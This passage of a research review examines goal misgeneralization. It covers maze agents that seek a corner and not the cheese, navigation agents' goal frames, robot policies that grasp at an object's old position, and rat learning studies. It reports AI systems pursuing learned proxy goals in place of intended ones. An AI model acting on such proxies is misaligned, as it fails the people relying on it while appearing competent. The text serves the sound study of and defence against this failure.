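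The measures also differ, which could explain part of the gap between 2% and 10%. At 2%, CoinRun agents reached the end without the coin less often, though some still did. In the corner maze, 10% is the share at which average return in distinguishing levels recovers.

### Choosing levels by regret

If the levels that would correct the agent are rare, training should use them more often. But the designer may not know which proxy goal the agent has learned, and so may not know which levels those are. The designer can use regret to find them, because an agent that pursues a proxy goal has high regret on levels where the proxy and the intended goal diverge.

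Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study minimax expected regret. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible. Their second theorem says that any policy $\pi$ within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

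for every mix of levels it might meet after training. The share of distinguishing levels in the original training mix, $\alpha$, doesn't appear.

The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level, which means that some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret against any adversary. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that one's therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one it actually encounters. In a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the guarantee weakens to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

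Real training methods only approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also edits levels it has trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, the edits to corner mazes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of distinguishing levels it had already found but couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

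In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seekers when 1% of training levels had displaced cheese, while standard training failed. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The training settings imply that it drew about 1.6 million new mazes during a run, so at the lowest share only about 16 of them would have had displaced cheese. Copying and varying those few mazes was apparently enough to produce a cheese-seeker.

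Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the resulting agents in one maze, putting the cheese at each of 122 squares in turn, and found that some agents still had blind spots, squares where they failed to collect it.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return. In a maze, a shortest-path algorithm can supply it: if the cheese is $d$ steps away, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Most tasks have no such algorithm. The practical alternative uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level:

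$$\text{estimated regret} = \text{best return so far} - \text{current average return}.$$

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse always goes to the corner. Its true regret is $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. If the mouse has ever reached the cheese by a direct route, the estimate will be about the same. If it has never found the cheese, the estimate is zero, and the method discards a level that the mouse badly needs to train on.

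Something like this seems to have happened in the third environment, Keys and Chests, where the mouse needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward only for chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse loses little by picking up every key it can. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes a lot of time. These levels had to make up about 10% of training for standard training to avoid the problem. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than standard training.

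Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the mouse is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the distinguishing levels look less valuable than they are. ACCEL's ability to edit levels probably made this worse by giving it more ways to follow a bad estimate of regret. ACCEL worked when it used exact regret.

An adversary that minimises return doesn't need an estimate of the best possible return, but it selects mazes in which walls cut the cheese off completely. For most training mixes, these unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer, compared with about 18% of the ordinary corner mazes. The agents received hardly any reward to learn from and did badly even with the cheese in the corner. Using regret avoids this problem because no policy can do better than zero in an unsolvable maze, so every policy has zero regret there.

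Selecting levels can't help if there are no distinguishing levels to choose from. When the original mix had none, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization only if its edits could put the cheese at a random square. With such edits, the designer doesn't need to know in advance that the mouse will prefer the corner, but does need to let the cheese move and reward the mouse for reaching it wherever it is.

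## What frame do navigation agents use when told their goal?

The maze mouse could learn its goal only from rewards in training, but simulated robots that navigate buildings are told their goal at the start of every run, so the designer chooses the frame. When the goal is a set of coordinates, they are usually measured from the agent's initial position, and a sensor helps convert them into directions the agent can follow. When the goal is an object or a photograph, the agent gets no coordinates and has to work out where the target is, which gives it more opportunity to learn a proxy.

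### Three ways to state a goal

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of goal. In a point-goal task, the agent must reach a location given as coordinates, such as 5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left of its starting point. In an object-goal task, it gets the name of a category. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "find a chair", where any chair in the unexplored building will do. In an image-goal task, the agent gets a photograph. The agent in *Think before Go* (2026), for instance, has only that photograph and the view from its own camera.

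| Task | What the agent must compute | What could replace the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point-goal | How far it has moved and turned, and a way around obstacles | The end of a memorised route, if the building never changes |
| Object-goal | What the object looks like, where it is likely to be, and where it has already looked | The object's usual place, such as the wall opposite the sofa for a television |
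| Image-goal | Where the camera stood, from a comparison of the photograph with the current view | A similar-looking place, or a prominent object in the photograph |

The last column lists what could happen in principle. In all three tasks, the agent typically moves forward 25 centimetres at a time, turns by 10 or 30 degrees, or declares that it has arrived. Its heading affects where "forward" takes it, so egocentric and world-aligned coordinates differ for this agent but didn't for the mouse.

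Anderson and colleagues recommend requiring agents to declare when they have arrived, because an agent shouldn't get credit for stumbling on its goal. A CoinRun agent that bumped into the coin while moving right would fail under this rule. The declaration also helps identify proxies, because it shows where the agent stops looking.

### Success weighted by path length

The standard score combines how often the agent succeeds with how direct its route is. Anderson and colleagues define success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the average score over all runs. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores

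$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{L}{P}\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and $P$ is the length of the path the agent took.

Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three runs. The agent walks 10 metres and succeeds, walks 20 metres and succeeds, then fails. Its scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average to an SPL of 0.5. An agent would also score 0.5 if it always succeeded but walked twice as far as necessary, or if it took the shortest path in half its runs and failed in the rest.

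SPL therefore gives little information about what an agent is seeking. A failed run scores zero whether the agent got lost or walked straight to the wrong place. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that SPL ignores pauses and turns on the spot, since neither lengthens the path.

### Keeping track of a point

A frame based on the agent's starting position is partly allocentric and partly egocentric. Its axes stay fixed to the building as the agent moves and turns during a run. But the agent's initial position and heading set those axes, so the same coordinates refer to a different spot in the building when the agent starts somewhere else.

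To use these coordinates, the agent has to know where the goal is relative to its current position and heading. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, write the update after each action as

$$\hat v_{t+1} = \hat H_t\,\hat v_t,$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the estimated position of the goal relative to the agent and $\hat H_t$ accounts for the agent's latest movement and turn. If the goal is 5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the left, turning left by 30 degrees puts it about 5.8 metres ahead and 0.1 metres to the left. An agent that kept using the original numbers would turn left again.

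Most early agents had a sensor, called GPS+Compass, that reported their exact position and heading relative to the start. In *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), the agent used this sensor to recalculate the target's position before each decision, so the network always received an egocentric target and didn't have to remember where it had started.

With this help, the agent nearly solved the task. The researchers trained it for 2.5 billion steps on 64 graphics processors in less than three days. The best version, which had a depth camera, reached the goal in 99.7% of validation runs in buildings it had never seen, with an SPL of 0.969.

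The agent had no map, yet it came surprisingly close to the shortest path. The researchers suggest that it had learned regularities in floor plans. To test this, they trained an agent with the position sensor but no camera. It did well over short distances, but for goals 20 to 25 metres away its SPL was 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with a camera. They conclude that regularities partly explain the short-range performance, while the camera matters much more at long range. They admit that the test is imperfect, because an agent without a camera can't tell a corridor from a bedroom and so may gain less from knowing how buildings are usually laid out.

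### Removing the position sensor

The agents in the same study depended heavily on the sensor. One with an ordinary colour camera and the sensor had an SPL of 0.929. Another, without the sensor, scored 0 after 100 million steps of training and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

Zhao and colleagues reported an even sharper fall in success rate, from 99.6% to 0.3%, when an agent trained with the sensor lost it and had to cope with noisy cameras and imprecise movements. Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) separated these causes in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* by keeping the noise but providing perfect position information. Their agent succeeded in 99.8% of runs, so the missing position information was the main problem.

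Much of that information can come from visual odometry, which estimates how the camera has moved by comparing consecutive images. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) combined it with a navigation policy. Zhao and colleagues later replaced the position sensor with a visual odometry network, without retraining the policy, and reached 71.7% success. Partsey and colleagues used more data and a larger network to raise the success rate to 94%, with an SPL of 0.74.

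They also trained their odometry network on mirrored images, swapping the labels "turn left" and "turn right" to match. This simulates a mirror-image building where the controls still work normally, unlike in the flipped view that Shah and colleagues gave their agent.

Errors in an agent's estimate of its position or heading can also look like goal misgeneralization. A 10-degree error in heading shifts the estimated location of a goal 10 metres away by about 1.7 metres. The agent could walk competently to the wrong spot and declare that it had arrived, well outside the 0.36-metre limit that Partsey and colleagues used. It would be pursuing the right goal while mistaken about where that goal was.

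Because the target is an input, such an agent can be redirected without editing its activations. Wijmans and colleagues froze a trained point-goal agent and trained a second network to give it target coordinates. The combined system could move away from its starting point or explore a building, though the original agent had not been trained for either task.

### What a blind agent remembers

A later paper, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), examined agents that had no camera. Each agent received the goal's coordinates in the starting frame, along with its current position and heading in the same frame. Its network therefore had to work out the direction to the goal. Once the agent was within half a metre of the goal, it also received the distance to it, because it didn't otherwise learn to stop reliably.

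The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of runs in new buildings, with an SPL of 0.629. They mostly followed walls by touch. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets had an SPL of 0.46, even when the researchers specified which way it should turn at each wall.

This ability depended on memory. The agents almost always failed when the researchers limited their memory to the current step, and longer memories continued to help up to about 1,000 steps. A linear classifier could also use an agent's memory to detect, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor.

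To test whether the memory contained anything like a map, the researchers copied it at the end of a run into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories. The second agent then repeated the journey from the beginning. It achieved an SPL of 0.85, well above the first agent's 0.629.

The copied memory accounted for about 0.13 of this improvement, since the second kind of agent scored about 0.72 with an empty memory. Some of the rest came from leaving out the 5% of runs in which the first agent had failed. Even so, 0.13 is a substantial gain, and the copied memory was just as useful for the return journey. The second agent also skipped detours and crossed areas the first had never visited, which a stored list of moves wouldn't explain.

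The researchers then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the real plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. Places an agent had visited on a detour were harder to recover, so the memory seems to retain more of what matters for reaching the goal.

The experiments show that the agent's memory contains enough spatial information to support new routes and to reconstruct part of a floor plan. They do not establish that the agent stores its goal on an allocentric map. The drawing network has many layers and could itself convert one frame into another. The agent also has no need to store the goal's coordinates, because it receives them as input at every step.

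The evidence that agents build maps is weaker for agents that can see. When the researchers tried to draw floor plans from the memory of a trained agent with a depth camera, the plans were better than those from an untrained agent on one measure and worse on another. They suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the obstacles and receives an egocentric target at every step may have little need for a map.

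### When the coordinates never change

The choice of frame can affect what an agent learns. In another experiment from the 2023 study, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single building, using coordinates fixed to that building. These agents memorised the shortest routes and succeeded in every training run, with an SPL of about 0.99, but they never succeeded in new buildings.

With fixed coordinates, the same numbers always refer to the same place, so an agent can learn that there is a wall at (4,2) and a doorway at (4,5). In the starting frame, those numbers refer to a different place in each run, so an agent without a camera can't use them to remember where things are in the building.

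However, the experiment changed the coordinates and the number of training buildings at the same time. To find out how much the frame mattered, one could train in one building with start-relative coordinates and in many buildings with fixed coordinates. The failure in new buildings also looks more like a loss of skill than a change of goal, because an agent that tries to follow a memorised route through an unfamiliar wall isn't competently pursuing any goal.

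This limits the location proxies that an agent can learn. If the agent's starting position and heading are random, an object has no fixed coordinates relative to the start, so the agent can't learn to seek it by such coordinates. It could still learn a place defined relative to other things, such as "opposite the sofa" or "at the end of the kitchen". The top-right corner of the maze was also this kind of place, defined relative to the outer walls.

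### What point-goal and object-goal agents encode

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) compared the memories of point-goal and object-goal agents in simulated rooms. The better object-goal agent found its target in 45.8% of runs, and the better point-goal agent in 92.5%. The researchers had the agents follow paths recorded by a human, then trained classifiers to predict facts about the surroundings from the 512 units of each agent's memory.

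The object-goal agent's memory contained information about whether the target was visible and about the target's distance and direction. It also contained information about which nearby places the agent could reach, especially those in front of it, and whether the agent had visited its current location before. The agent didn't appear to have learned how far it was from its starting point.

The point-goal agent's memory did contain its distance from the start, and the agent seemed to rely less on vision. The classifiers could also recover the distance and direction of its target, but they could do so even from untrained networks, because the agent received both numbers as inputs.

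To see which information the agents used, Dwivedi and colleagues fixed selected units at their average values. For the object-goal agent, fixing ten units related to the target made its routes much less efficient, while fixing 50 random units had little effect. For the point-goal agent, fixing the 50 units most related to its distance from the start reduced its success almost to zero. But six of those units also encoded the distance to the target, and fixing only those six drastically reduced success. The 50-unit result therefore doesn't show that the agent needed information about its distance from the start.

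These results fit an egocentric code for the target, at least while it is in view. They don't rule out an allocentric one, because the classifiers predicted positions relative to the agent or its starting point, not positions in the room's coordinates.

### Looking in the usual place

Object-goal navigation is harder because the agent has to find the target before it can go there. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) notes that the agent that nearly solved point-goal navigation succeeded in only 6% of object-goal runs. The agent couldn't tell from its own position whether it was getting closer to an object it hadn't found.

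Expectations about where things usually are can help an agent find them. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes guessing likely object locations as one of the skills the task requires. An agent that uses such a guess only to decide where to look first doesn't have a location proxy. For example, an agent looking for a television should check the living room before the bathroom, but move on if the living room has no television. An agent with a location proxy would go to the living room and declare that it had arrived, even if there was no television there.

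The clearest test would therefore be to remove the television and see whether the agent still stops opposite the sofa. An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish the two strategies when the object is in its usual place. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) counts a run as successful if the agent stops within a metre of the right kind of object, at a point from which the object could be seen, so a success doesn't show whether the agent recognised it.

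Failures are more informative. *RTNav* (2026) reports that on two standard benchmarks, its agent failed mostly because it ran out of time, not because it stopped in the wrong place. This is some evidence against a location proxy, since an agent using one should stop confidently at places where the object is missing. The paper also reports that the agent reached sofas by relatively efficient routes, probably because sofas are large and tend to be in predictable rooms. Either property could make sofas easy to find, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of room layout.

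*User-Centric Object Navigation* (2026) comes closer to moving the cheese, because it places objects where a particular person habitually leaves them, which may not be where common sense suggests. Even with perfect object detection and a description of the relevant habits, agents didn't succeed very often. The researchers attribute this to poor planning, weak memory of where the agent had searched, and a failure to revise guesses after finding nothing. So an agent that keeps returning to the usual place might have the right goal but be bad at updating its beliefs.

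Language models are one source of these expectations, but they may not help much. In *Distilling LLM Prior to Flow Model for Generalizable Agent's Imagination* (2025), removing a language model's knowledge of room layouts lowered the success rate only from 48.8% to 47.6% in one comparison. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) found that language models' placement of an object didn't depend on the type of room. That didn't make a simulated search less efficient, because the real positions of a given kind of object also varied little between room types. But the search took place within one room, so it didn't test cases where an agent has to choose which room to enter.

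Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ignore location when it matters. *VISOR* (2026) describes an agent told to find a mirror to the right of a lamp and below a drawer. The agent went to the first mirror it saw, treating any mirror as the goal.

Success rates remain well below those for point-goals. In *Semantic Evidence Regulation via Relational Bias for Zero-Shot Object Navigation* (2026), a version of the system with one component removed succeeded in 65.4% of runs, with an SPL of 0.292. Such figures are hard to compare because the buildings, object categories and rules for success vary. *EffiNav* (2026) points out that in one benchmark the agent can sometimes see its target just by turning around at the start, so some runs barely involve a search.

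Varying position systematically makes it less useful as a cue. *LCLA* (2026) tested a real robot with six starting positions and six object positions, with the target sometimes on the left of the camera's view and sometimes on the right. A second object was always in sight, so the robot couldn't succeed reliably by approaching whatever stood out or by favouring one side.

### Shortcuts to a photograph

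An image-goal agent has to infer a position from two views. If the photograph shows a bed from the doorway, the goal is the doorway, and an agent that walks up to the bed has gone to the wrong place. (Some versions of the task use a photograph to identify an object instead, in which case the bed would be correct.)

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied whether navigation rewards alone can teach agents to compare their current view with the goal image. They found that some of the success of recent methods came from simulator settings that allowed shortcuts. But probes tended to recover the relative position and orientation of the two views more accurately from the activations of agents that navigated better. This suggests that navigation training can teach the geometric comparison the task requires, although the correlation doesn't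 show that the agents used it to choose their moves.

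## Do robot policies follow the object or its usual position?

Most robot policies tested for this reach for the object's usual position. When experimenters swapped a simulated arm's target object with another object on the table, five of six policies closed the gripper at the target's old position in nearly every run.

All six are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output arm movements. Developers usually start from a network that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots. Like the object-goal navigation agents, these models get no coordinates for the object.

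### A benchmark where little moves

The standard benchmark for these models is LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built to study how robots keep old skills while learning new ones. It has 130 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. In one suite of ten tasks, the objects keep the same arrangement and only the task changes.

The usual test repeats the training tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the instruction, objects, surroundings and definition of success are the same as in training, and that the starting positions differ too little for a person to notice. A policy can therefore score well by learning where to reach in each task. The test has no equivalent of the distinguishing levels in the maze experiments.

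*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audits five robot benchmarks for four weaknesses, including shortcuts that let a policy pass. LIBERO failed several of the checks.

### Moving the object

LIBERO-PRO is a stress test that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO nearly always failed when the test moved the objects. The success rates of two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units. For a newer model, π0.5, this didn't happen until about 0.4.

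When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. The soup result is weaker evidence, because the requested object was missing and the policy may have selected the most similar object available.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such cases by recording where the gripper first closed in five LIBERO tasks. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. The table gives percentages of 100 or 200 runs per model.

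| Model | Object moved: closes at its old place | Object moved: closes on the object | New request: closes at the original task's place | New request: closes at the requested object's training place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
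| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

All six models mostly went to a familiar place, but they relied on different cues to choose it. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went where the scene's original task required, regardless of the instruction. π0 responded to the instruction, but it went to where the newly requested object had stood in that object's training task, even though the object was somewhere else in this scene. Both behaviors use location as a proxy, and Zhang and colleagues call them the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut.

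In an earlier test, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed only the request. In *LIBERO-Plus*, they asked models for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to pick up alphabet soup. The models usually carried out the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Because the soup was still in its usual place, this test could not show whether the models were seeking the soup or the place.

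### Failures of other kinds

LIBERO-Plus changes the LIBERO tasks in seven ways. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for four of them. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or target moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
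| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 76.5 |

Only the last column is directly relevant to location proxies, and it combines two changes: extra objects and a moved target. Several models coped well with extra objects but did much worse when the target moved, which Fei and colleagues describe as positional bias. Combining the two changes may partly explain why π0 succeeds in 70.4% of these runs but, according to Zhang and colleagues, in only 0.2% when the target is moved in LIBERO-PRO's object suite.

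Rewording the instruction did little harm to the stronger models, but this doesn't show that they understood the new wording, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well in LIBERO's object suite without an instruction as with one.

Moving the camera or the arm hurt performance more. These failures look more like a loss of skill, because the object was still in its usual place and a policy that reached for that place should have succeeded.

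The same two changes could reveal the frame in which a policy stores the remembered position, if experimenters recorded where the gripper closed. Moving the camera would shift that point if the policy stored a position in the picture, but not if it stored one relative to the robot's base. LIBERO's actions specify changes in the gripper's pose, so a policy that replayed a memorised movement from a new starting pose would miss the object by roughly the change in the gripper's starting position. Success rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities from a general failure to cope with the changes. But the models aren't replaying movements blindly, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera.

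A success rate also doesn't show at what point a run failed. When LIBERO-PRO moved the objects in its spatial suite, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of runs but completed none of the tasks. In those runs, the failure came after the robot reached the object, so it isn't evidence of a location proxy.

How far the object has moved also matters. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to new positions and left their old places empty. π0 reached 42.5% of targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved further. Perhaps π0 moves the arm towards the object's usual position and then uses the cameras for the final approach, much as a mouse in a maze might head for the upper right and then look for cheese.

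### Does the policy know where the object went?

When π0.5 moves an arm to an object's old position, the reason is often not that the network has lost track of the object.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a transformer's input draws on the other parts. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the part of the image containing the moved object was about 6.4 times the average. In π0, it was only 0.8 times the average, so attention from the name wasn't concentrated on the object.

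Attention doesn't show that the network uses this information, so the researchers blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction can influence the arm. On the grounding route, the words affect how the network processes the image, which then affects the movement. The direct route from the words to the movement bypasses image processing.

With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. This count leaves out cases where the object had moved to another task's usual place. Blocking the grounding route reduced the count to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The direct route therefore pulls the arm towards the object's old place, and the grounding route pulls it towards the object itself. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

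The researchers used this result to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step in generating a movement, π0.5 computes a velocity $v$, which turns random noise into an action. They measured how much $v$ changed when they blocked each route, which gave a grounding effect $v_g$ (here limited to the objects' names and the main camera) and a direct effect $v_d$. They then replaced $v$ with

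$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

This strengthens the pull towards the object and removes the direct effect. In LIBERO-PRO's object suite with moved targets, the arm reached the target in 52.6% of runs, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the multipliers using some of the starting states they later tested on, which may have slightly inflated the results.

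The correction didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name only slightly favored the right object. Where it did help, the network must already have been able to reach the object's new position.

Giving the instruction more weight can make a robot less likely to reach the requested object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes doing this by comparing the model's output with and without the instruction, and reports fewer failures to follow changed requests. But when Zhang and colleagues applied the method to π0.5 after the alphabet soup had been moved, the arm reached the soup in 5 of 50 runs, compared with 21 without the method. It usually went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

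*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found a similar gap in other tests. After the instruction changed, the requested target could still be recovered from the policies' internal activations, but the new instruction often did not redirect the arm.

### How datasets tie a view to a place

LIBERO is small, but policies can learn similar shortcuts from larger datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) examines Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory's recordings show a narrow range of scenes and tasks, with little overlap between laboratories. A policy can therefore identify a recording's source from its background or camera angle and infer the likely task from that source.

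Their simplest case has two equally large datasets with no camera viewpoints or object positions in common. Within each dataset, viewpoint and position are independent. But in the combined data, the viewpoint reveals which dataset a recording came from, which gives one bit of information about the object's position. If $I$ is this shared information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, then

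$$\frac{2I(\text{position},\text{viewpoint})}{H(\text{position})+H(\text{viewpoint})} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of position and viewpoint within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one position per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions in each, $C$ is 8 and the ratio falls to 1/3.

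Even then, the viewpoint narrows eight possible positions to four. More variety within each dataset makes the shortcut less useful, but the viewpoint reveals less about the position only if the datasets overlap.

Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO by training policies on two sets of positions, each paired with its own range of viewpoints, then swapping the viewpoints at test time. Policies with little variety in their training data relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Adding variety within each dataset and making the datasets more alike generally helped. But increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced one model's success to zero, because each task now had its own viewpoint.

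π0 was trained on a real arm to handle one object seen from one camera and a second object seen from another. When the cameras were swapped, it succeeded in only 20% of runs and often did the wrong task. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75%. Adding artificial images of each scene from the other camera's viewpoint instead raised it to 55%. The experiment shows that the viewpoint can determine which task the policy attempts, but not whether the policy then seeks an object or a place.

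Extra training data can also leave the location proxy intact. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional runs, which raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. They generated these runs by replaying the original movements in altered scenes and keeping those that succeeded. A replayed movement can succeed only if the target is still roughly where it was, and they left out runs with moved targets because they couldn't generate them reliably.

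### Scores for newer models

Newer models score better on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, but acknowledges that its method doesn't by itself handle large rearrangements of the scene. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) fell from 96.75% to 80.03% without extra training. Both totals combine all seven kinds of change, so they are weak evidence of how well the models handle moved targets.

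*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds interventions while the robot is working, and still finds large weaknesses in models that score well on ordinary tests. Comparisons with the first LIBERO-PRO results need care because Zhou and colleagues report that π0 never succeeded in the goal suite with moved objects, while Zhang and colleagues report a 14% success rate. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of the software that loads LIBERO-PRO's tasks, so version differences may explain some of the disagreement.

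### Imitation instead of reward

The maze mouse learned from rewards, whereas most of these robot policies learned by behavioural cloning, which means copying a person's movements. In simplified form, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \mathcal{L}\bigl(\pi(o_t,\text{task}),\,a_t\bigr),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses, $a_t$ is what the person did, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. LIBERO defines success for each task, but behavioural cloning doesn't use that definition. There was no reward to misgeneralize, and calling the old position the policy's "goal" is a loose way of describing where its movements tend to end.

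The ambiguity in training is the same as in the maze, though, because the soup never moves, so a person's movements towards it fit both reaching for the object and reaching for its place. π0.5 is a plausible case of goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a reward, because it had the skill to reach many moved objects without retraining. The case for π0 is weaker, because blocking either route produced no clear reaches to the moved object.

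RIPT-VLA was rewarded for completing tasks, but in LIBERO-Plus it did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the layout changed. That is unsurprising if the rewarded runs used the familiar layouts, where reaching for the remembered position also earns the reward. Fei and colleagues report its success rate but not where its gripper closed, so it is unclear whether it was reaching for the old position.

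## In what frame do animals encode goals?

Animals encode goals in several frames, often more than one at once. A rat that reliably finds food in a maze may have learned a place, a compass direction or a turn. The one it uses depends on its training and on what it can see. Neurons in different parts of the brain also use different frames. In flies, researchers have traced how a goal defined relative to the world becomes a command to turn left or right.

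### A place or a turn?

In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns a maze. Clark Hull thought it acquires habits, such as turning right at a junction. Edward Tolman thought it learns the layout of its surroundings and uses that to decide where to go. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested the two views in a plus-shaped maze, starting rats from one arm on some trials and from the opposite arm on others. For one group, the food was always in the same arm, so the rats had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For a second group, the food changed arms so that a right turn always led to it.

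Rats trained until they had made ten correct runs in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group reached this standard, but only three of the eight in the turning group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and colleagues concluded that going to a place is simpler for a rat than learning to turn right.

Other laboratories soon found the opposite. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes an experiment by Blodgett and McCutchan in a plain room whose only landmark was a reflective disc. After training, they moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that used the disc to locate the food should have gone to the opposite arm of the maze, but most rats made the same turn as before.

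After a decade of mixed results, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are not place learners or turn learners by nature. The later evidence that Goodman reviews supports this. Rats tend to learn places in rooms full of visible objects, and turns in bare rooms or under stress. They also learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart, and turns faster when the gap is 15 to 30 minutes.

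### From place to turn

*Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine* (Packard and McGaugh, 1996) showed that the length of training also matters. Rats always started from the same box and always found food in the same arm, four trials a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, each rat started from the opposite box. A rat that went to the usual arm counted as a place learner, and one that made its usual turn, which now led to the other arm, counted as a turn learner.

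Three minutes before each test, the rats received an injection in one of two brain regions, the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Some got salt water and others got lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salt water | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

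The last result is the most informative. By day 16, untreated rats were making the same turn out of habit, but silencing the caudate nucleus made rats go to the place where the food had been again. The rats still remembered the place after their behaviour stopped depending on it, so an ordinary test on day 16 would have missed the place memory.

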